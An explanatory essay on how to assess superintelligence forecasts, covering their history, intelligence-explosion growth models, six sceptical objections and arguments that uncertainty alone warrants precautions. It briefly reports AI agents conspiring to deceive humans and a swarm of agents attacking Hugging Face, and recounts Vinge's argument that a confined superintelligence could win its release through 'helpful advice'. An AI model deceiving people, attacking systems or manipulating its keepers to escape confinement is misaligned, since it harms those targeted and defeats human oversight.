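# How to judge superintelligence forecasts and reason about the range of outcomes they describe

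## What superintelligence forecasts claim and what people dispute about them

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Forecasters try to predict when one will exist, how quickly it will follow from today's AI, and what will happen to people afterwards. The outcomes they predict for people range from an end to scarcity to human extinction. Some people who build AI expect these events within a few years, while some economists expect AI to raise living standards about as much as earlier technologies did.

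### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence. It means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level, though forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One requires only that a machine do most human professions as well as a typical human. Another requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes close to superintelligence.

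An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability grows faster and faster. Most writers use "singularity" for a point at which AI surpasses humans and change becomes too fast to predict. In growth models, it means that output becomes infinite in finite time. Exponential growth never does this, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. But if the first doubling takes eight years, the second four, the third two, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years, because the sum 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... never exceeds 16. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means that growth in the model keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

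Politicians have recently begun to use "superintelligence" more loosely. US President Donald Trump wants to rename AI "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to the term. This usage includes ordinary chatbots, which forecasters do not call superintelligent.

### Sixty years of forecasts

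The statistician I. J. Good made the core argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

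The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also reported the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good had imagined a last invention that would serve people if it stayed docile, but Vinge thought no such machine would remain anyone's tool, and he named human extinction as one possible result.

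In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that getting from the machines of the time to human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the second step might take days rather than years. He also argued that copies of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing to make, so one mind could soon become very many.

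In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more optimistic forecast, with human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity around 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It combines a projection that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s with yearly spending on computation and a guess at the amount of machine computation that would disrupt human society. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the 2045 date and described the singularity as people merging with AI through virtual neurons in the cloud. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

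The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a dated story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. They have since updated their forecasts. Vinge and Kurzweil mostly extended hardware trends. *AI 2027* also extends trends, but only through 2026, and after that its timetable depends on AI doing AI research.

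### The chain of claims

In a typical forecast, AI reaches human level, speeds up AI research, goes on to far surpass human capability, and changes the world for good or ill.

*AI 2027* is specific enough to show how the middle steps connect. In its scenario, a company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, and a multiplier measures how much that AI speeds up the company's work. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 by January 2027 with a newer model. During 2027, the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. This pace was roughly the authors' median guess, and they thought the change could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

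The paper's own arithmetic shows that a high multiplier does not guarantee a large explosion. If the cost of training a model of given ability has halved every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the AI would reach them after about 18 to 37 days. The total gain in capability therefore depends on how much room for improvement remains, as well as on how fast the AI works.

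An earlier step in the chain can also fail. Vinge described a future in which engineers cannot automate the design of ever more complex hardware, so performance levels off and the runaway never starts. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

Even very capable AI might not change the world immediately. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

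For the final step, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", from roughly the same premises. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also includes the extremes. It plots American output per person up to 2050, with one line for a world without scarcity and another for human extinction. Wynne and Derr gave both lines little weight because, as of mid-2025, they saw little empirical evidence for either. Output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through electrification, computers and two world wars. They found it more reasonable to suppose that AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would make output per person a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. A range from Goldman Sachs runs from 0.3 to 3.0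 points, with a median of 1.5, so Wynne and Derr's choice was cautious even by the standards of ordinary economic forecasting.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents, alone or in groups, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they do part of the work of building their successors. In December 2025 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues report. Newer models have since overtaken it. In February 2026 OpenAI called one of its models its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". In July a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and a series of hacks in those months showed that agents can conspire to deceive humans, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is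 a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). So the second step of the chain has begun, at least in the sense that AI contributes to AI research. Forecasters still disagree about how much AI can speed up that research, and for how long.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about superintelligence are often answering different questions: whether it is possible at all, how likely it is by a given date, and what to do while unsure. Someone can show that 2027 is too early without showing that superintelligence is impossible, or grant that it is possible without accepting any date or policy.

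Vinge reports an example from August 1992, when the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biological tissue, but they disagreed about when hardware would match the brain's raw power, with answers ranging from soon to possibly never. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most expected parity to take ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

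People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about what to do. Vinge and the engineer Eric Drexler both expected superhuman intelligence in the near future, and both saw it as a threat. Drexler proposed confining the machines, physically or with built-in rules, and using their results safely. Vinge replied that a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Good also expected such machines within decades, but he wanted people to build them quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently and have different options.

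### Probability, calibration and expected value

The question about dates has to be answered with a probability, and deciding how to act requires a way to use that probability. Three ideas come up repeatedly.

A subjective probability is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. For example, someone waiting for a friend may be 70% sure that she will be late tonight. Tonight happens only once, so the 70% describes a belief rather than a measured frequency, such as the share of trains that ran late last year.

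Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on about 30 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. A single rainy day would be very little evidence for or against the forecaster's calibration. Superintelligence forecasts are hard to check for the same reason, because superintelligence will arrive once or not at all.

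The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a driver can either buy a €5 parking ticket or risk a 10% chance of a €60 fine, the risk has an expected cost of €6 (0.1 × 60), so the ticket is cheaper on average. An unlikely outcome can still greatly affect the sum if its stakes are enormous, and much of the argument about extinction is about whether such outcomes should influence decisions that much.

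### Public reactions in 2026

In 2026 the dispute reached heads of government. In July thousands of employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to take part in regulating AI, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. On September 14 Trump responded by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thought the alarm was excessive.

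At the United Nations on September 22, Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI and predicted that the technology would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect an impact of the same order but disagree with Trump about the danger. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned the same day of AI agents "going rogue" and asked for a multilateral framework to manage the risks.

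Trump's tone on AI softened in November. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States well behind China, according to bdnews24's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "bad elements", and again opposed regulation that would stifle it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), so only his rhetoric has changed so far. Xi had told him that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to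 Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Many Americans are warier of AI data centres than their president is. In an August 2026 survey by the news outlet Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed building them in their communities, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* (2026). This is weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence, because critics of data centres also complain of noise and environmental damage, and a person can object to both without having an opinion on whether machines will surpass humans.

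## Testing the reasons for dismissing the forecasts

Sceptics give six main reasons for dismissing superintelligence forecasts. They say that intelligence is not one scale, that self-improvement will meet diminishing returns, that current methods lack something essential, that society absorbs technology slowly, that the forecasts resemble religion or marketing, and that earlier forecasts failed. A person can accept any one of these reasons without the rest, and some rule out far more than others.

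### Intelligence is not one scale

Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that people discussing superintelligence switch between two meanings of "intelligence". One is cognitive ability, part of which IQ tests measure. The other is the general ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, energy and culture. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster. Most machines and power plants already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even brilliant engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. Vinding adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slightly declined.

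The AI researcher François Chollet objects instead that minds develop to suit a particular body, environment and culture, so there is no all-purpose ability that a machine could increase without limit. In 2019 he also defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a system that needs vast amounts of training data can be very skilled without being very intelligent.

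The same doubt applies to the scales forecasters use. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* describes someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Common statistical models treat these as two equal steps, but that does not mean the person gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. A shared measurement error could explain both results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of four metrics, a coding test that gave models five attempts and no external tools.

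The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the same progress can look very different depending on how it is measured. Suppose a system goes from one mistake in ten tasks to one in a thousand. Its average run between mistakes becomes a hundred times longer, while its accuracy rises from 90% to 99.9%. If the system stops making mistakes altogether, the average run becomes infinite and accuracy reaches 100%. METR's time horizon resembles the average run, so even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test.

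These points are good reasons to doubt a claim that AI will be "a thousand times smarter" than people. They matter less to the claim that AI will exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, because anyone can check that task by task without computing an overall score. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the concept of intelligence. His version requires one capacity that helps its owner build systems with more of it, such as programming, and a second capacity that people care about and that increases with the first. Whether the second does increase is an empirical question, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

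Given Vinding's distinction, someone who predicts that superhuman thinking will quickly give AI power over the physical world has to explain where the energy, factories and time will come from. But the distinction leaves open whether a machine could outperform people at all intellectual work, and Vinding says that machines are already superhuman in countless domains.

### Self-improvement meets diminishing returns

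Many forecasts depend on AI improving AI, and Chalmers gives the clearest version of the argument that this leads to superintelligence:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence unless "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stop people or machines from using their abilities. By "soon" he means within decades, though he allows centuries for the first premise.

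He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he argues that once a method such as machine learning works, people can usually extend it by improving the algorithm or training for longer. The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

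The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach human level. But he argues from five premises that there is no good reason to expect AI's intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

The first reason for dismissing the forecasts is that they make an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Rapid growth also tends to stop. World population had been growing faster and faster, and in 1960 a well-known model projected that it would become infinite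 by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's second premise is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so they had to spend far more to keep pace.

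The third premise is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. The fourth is that physical limits hinder progress. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

The fifth premise is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

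Thorstad concludes that advocates carry a heavy burden of proof, and he thinks Chalmers has not met it. Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in design ability, designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is a single comparison from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right, because one comparison cannot show that returns stay high over dozens of generations, and Chalmers himself names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

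It does not follow that self-improvement must fizzle out. Ideas can get harder to find while progress speeds up, provided that the supply of researchers grows fast enough, and better AI software increases that supply because the same chips can then do more research. Ord explains the standard model of this process. If A is the efficiency of AI software and the amount of computing power stays fixed, then

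growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23%, so progress accelerates despite diminishing returns. If the two values are swapped, every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19%. The outcome therefore depends on whether λ is larger than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get. The median AI researcher in a survey it cites gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

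The model makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for any strong one, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls implausible for AI research. The paper distinguishes efficiency, which gives a company more automated researchers, from capability, which lets them do new kinds of work. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that if extra thinking cannot replace experiments, a shortage of computing power will stall the process however good the AI becomes.

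Ord adds another limit, the time it takes to go around the loop once. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if this time falls rapidly towards zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing better ways to pretrain a model takes months. Ord expects each of these times to have a minimum. He thinks growth would probably accelerate for a while, settle into a very fast exponential and finally level off. This supports Thorstad's doubts about growth towards infinity, but growth can still be very fast without approaching infinity. A loop that increases capability by 10% every week, without speeding up, multiplies it by about 140 in a year.

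For this reason, *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. One critic replied online that the paper's model treats copies of an AI as if they were separate researchers, although a company staffed by copies of one person would share all of that person's blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copying a talented engineer at least avoids hiring weaker and weaker ones.

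Until recently, sceptics could also point to the lack of any sign that a self-improvement loop had begun. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states that every experiment in self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then stalled. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing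 returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The faster pace of AI research is serious evidence against the claim that self-improvement stalls at once, but it does not prove that self-improvement can sustain itself. Humans still do part of the research, and METR cautioned that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

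If Thorstad is right, his argument most weakens forecasts in which one system leaps ahead of everyone within days or months. Without such a leap, he says, it is harder to argue that humans would go extinct, because rivals would have time to compete and people would have time to react. His argument does not rule out superintelligence arriving gradually over some decades.

### Current methods lack something essential

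Other critics expect today's AI to stall before it can take over AI research. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because, in his view, they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on such "world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models cope badly with situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether high test scores reflect understanding. In 2025 she and her colleagues tested models on abstract puzzles about grids of coloured squares. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models were about as accurate as people,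 but the rules they gave for their answers relied on superficial features more often than people's did.

METR compared AI systems by how long their tasks take human experts. People on social media extended the trend and predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take more than an hour. In spring 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus considered this prediction absurd, a judgement that events have since tested. He praised the care METR had put into its 107 problems but rejected its way of measuring difficulty.

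METR's trend continued, and before the end of 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of nearly five hours. By August 2026, according to Ord, METR was warning that its test could not measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, the length of its longest tasks. The prediction about messy work is harder to judge. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handled much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. So Marcus was wrong to dismiss the trend, though he had reason to doubt that it would carry over to messier work.

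The belief that larger models would stop bringing gains has a similarly mixed record. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's records show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. During the flat period, OpenAI's models improved mostly through later stages of training and through reasoning at length before answering. Ord worries that this pattern is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Still, anyone who thought the plateau in pretraining meant that progress had ended was wrong. Rodriguez notes that AI also helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, which is hard to reconcile with the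 view that these systems only repeat what they have read.

Current systems may still lack some skills that METR's test does not cover. Ord names continual learning, learning from few examples, and creativity. He also warns that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where answers can't be checked this way.

Even if these critics are entirely right, it would only mean that AI needs new methods. LeCun himself expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, and he is trying to build the missing parts. How long the need for new methods delays superintelligence depends on how hard they are to find and whether AI can help find them.

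### Society absorbs technology slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI advances quickly, its effects will take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Hospitals, courts and power companies adopt AI cautiously because mistakes can do serious harm, and experience with real users takes time to gather, however well a model scores in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had reorganised production around it. They expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI. They also reject attempts to put a probability on human extinction.

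*AI as Normal Technology* led some readers to think, because of its title, that Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to have little effect. In later essays, they explained that "normal" does not mean small, predictable or harmless, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. In November 2025 they wrote a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about whether it would come soon, so much of the dispute is about whether AI can improve itself and whether current methods are enough to build strong AGI.

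AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of such questions can change answers by 10 to 15 years, much less than the 69-year gap between these dates. Naam's evidence that AI does worse in real work than on benchmarks also supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

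The main weakness of their argument is that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few AI companies even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly. These companies adopt their own tools immediately and don't need outside customers before using them in research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that adoption there is already fast. Slow adoption also gives little protection from AI that nobody chose to adopt, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

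If the economy absorbs AI slowly, that is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden mass unemployment or an economy that doubles every year. Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to dismiss forecasts about what AI companies will have in their data centres, or about what a hostile system could do with it.

### The forecasts resemble religion or marketing

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine strangers in robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO is about to arrive. You could debate the details of their belief, or you could conclude from their robes that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thought both approaches count against superintelligence, and he called belief in it a kind of religion for people who consider themselves too rational for religion.

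Some writing about superintelligence does resemble religious faith. Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology would make even death a problem that people can solve. Thorstad recalls that in 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the confidence back to Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted but that this was "not important". Being certain of an outcome while knowing little about how it will happen does look more like faith than forecasting. But *Making AI Inevitable* also distinguishes people who consider the singularity inevitable from those who consider it a likely possibility, and the comparison to faith fits the second group much less well.

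Others see commercial power behind the forecasts. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) describes the singularity as the "guiding metaphysical desire" behind a push for general AI that makes corporations the centre of social authority. More recent critics say more simply that warnings about all-powerful AI advertise the companies that sell it.

A person's motive for making a claim affects how much evidence the claim provides. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is close, whether or not it is. The announcement is then no evidence either way. If the chance is 90% when superintelligence is close and 45% when it isn't, the announcement doubles the odds that it is close. The motive doesn't make the claim false in either case, so treating it as a disproof is also a mistake. People on both sides have motives. Jensen Huang, who considered the alarm excessive, was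 running a company that sells AI chips.

The motive behind a claim matters most when nobody else can check the claim. Readers have to trust METR and Anthropic on the redacted part of METR's findings, so a sceptic may reasonably discount it. An equation, a published dataset or a working program does not become less reliable because its author has religious hopes or shares in the company. OpenAI's pretraining records gave its competitors a clearer picture of its progress, which makes them more informative than a slogan that puts the company at no disadvantage.

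In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) applied this kind of sorting to the whole debate. He found that some "singularities" are implausible or incoherent and that the ones in pulp fiction are not scientific hypotheses. He did not think this settled the matter for the remaining versions, because in his view the debate had barely begun.

### Earlier forecasts failed

In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, in an article he later marked as obsolete. His prediction was wrong, as was Good's earlier one about the twentieth century. Chalmers describes the history of AI as a series of methods that raised great hopes and then disappointed. He thinks this should lower people's confidence, because many of the failed predictions did not look unreasonable at the time.

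Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 statements about the future of AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, regardless of decade. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. If forecasters tend to say "in about 20 years" in every decade, their answer is very weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

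Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and people still quote this finding. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so their study cannot show that expertise is worthless.

Failed forecasts also don't prove that superintelligence will never arrive. Until an invention arrives, every forecast of it whose date has passed has been wrong, whether the invention is late or never comes. Many of the 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed were still in the future when they wrote. Vinge's window runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, so neither forecast has failed yet.

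Cautious forecasts have a poor recent record as well. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. The 2047 date in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite was 13 years earlier than the date in a survey from the previous year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The overall record is a reason to distrust precise dates, including late ones.

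### What the six arguments can rule out

None of the six arguments shows that superintelligence is impossible. Anyone who denies the possibility would have to believe that the brain does something no artificial system could reproduce, or that human intelligence is already near the highest possible level. Chalmers sees little evidence for the first view, though he does not regard it as settled, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit. The argument about scales comes closest to a denial, because a forecast with no clear meaning cannot be true. A forecast avoids that objection if it names the tasks on which AI will beat people.

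Three arguments concern delay. Diminishing returns could turn an intelligence explosion lasting months into decades of steadier progress, or stop progress at some level above ours. Missing ingredients could postpone the explosion, and slow adoption could hold back its effects on most of the economy. These arguments should change a person's predicted dates the most, and new evidence can strengthen or weaken each of them, as METR's findings did in 2026.

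Comparing the forecasts with religion and marketing only discredits the forecasters, which justifies ignoring a prediction that rests on their word alone. The record of failed predictions mostly does the same, but it also justifies wider margins of error around any predicted date, whoever proposes it.

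## Testing the argument that uncertainty alone is reason to pay attention

Someone can find all six of the sceptics' reasons persuasive and still be unsure whether superintelligence will arrive within ten years. Some philosophers think this uncertainty is reason enough for society to be studying the danger already, if nobody can rule out an early arrival or a disaster afterwards. This argument assumes less than *AI 2027* does, because it doesn't require a likely date or a story about what will happen.

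### Chappell's argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, sets it out in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that politics will. Reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
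3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose their power over the future.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

Chappell concludes that AI risk urgently calls for research and precautions. He leaves open which precautions, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. He usually can't tell whether they are confident the risk is negligible or think society should ignore even a risk that isn't negligible. He finds both positions unreasonable.

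The steps include a probability for the arrival of superintelligence but none for what happens next. If the chance of arrival within five years is 1% and the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 10%, the overall risk within five years is 0.1%. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that guarding against a global catastrophe is worth some of society's resources unless people can put its probability below perhaps one in a million. With a 1% chance of arrival, someone would have to be more than 99.99% sure that humanity would survive to put the risk that low. Someone who is only 99% sure of survival would have to put the chance of arrival within five years below one in ten thousand.

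Chappell bases his threshold on a comparison with nuclear power plants. He trusts that any given reactor has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, and he still wants it to have safety engineers. A global catastrophe would be far worse, so a much smaller probability should justify precautions. He considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% a modest estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes this century, leans towards 1%, and admits that these are "basically made-up numbers".

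The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, also defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. He points out that institutions already put the burden of proof on whichever side could make the worse mistake. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. So Price thinks people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it.

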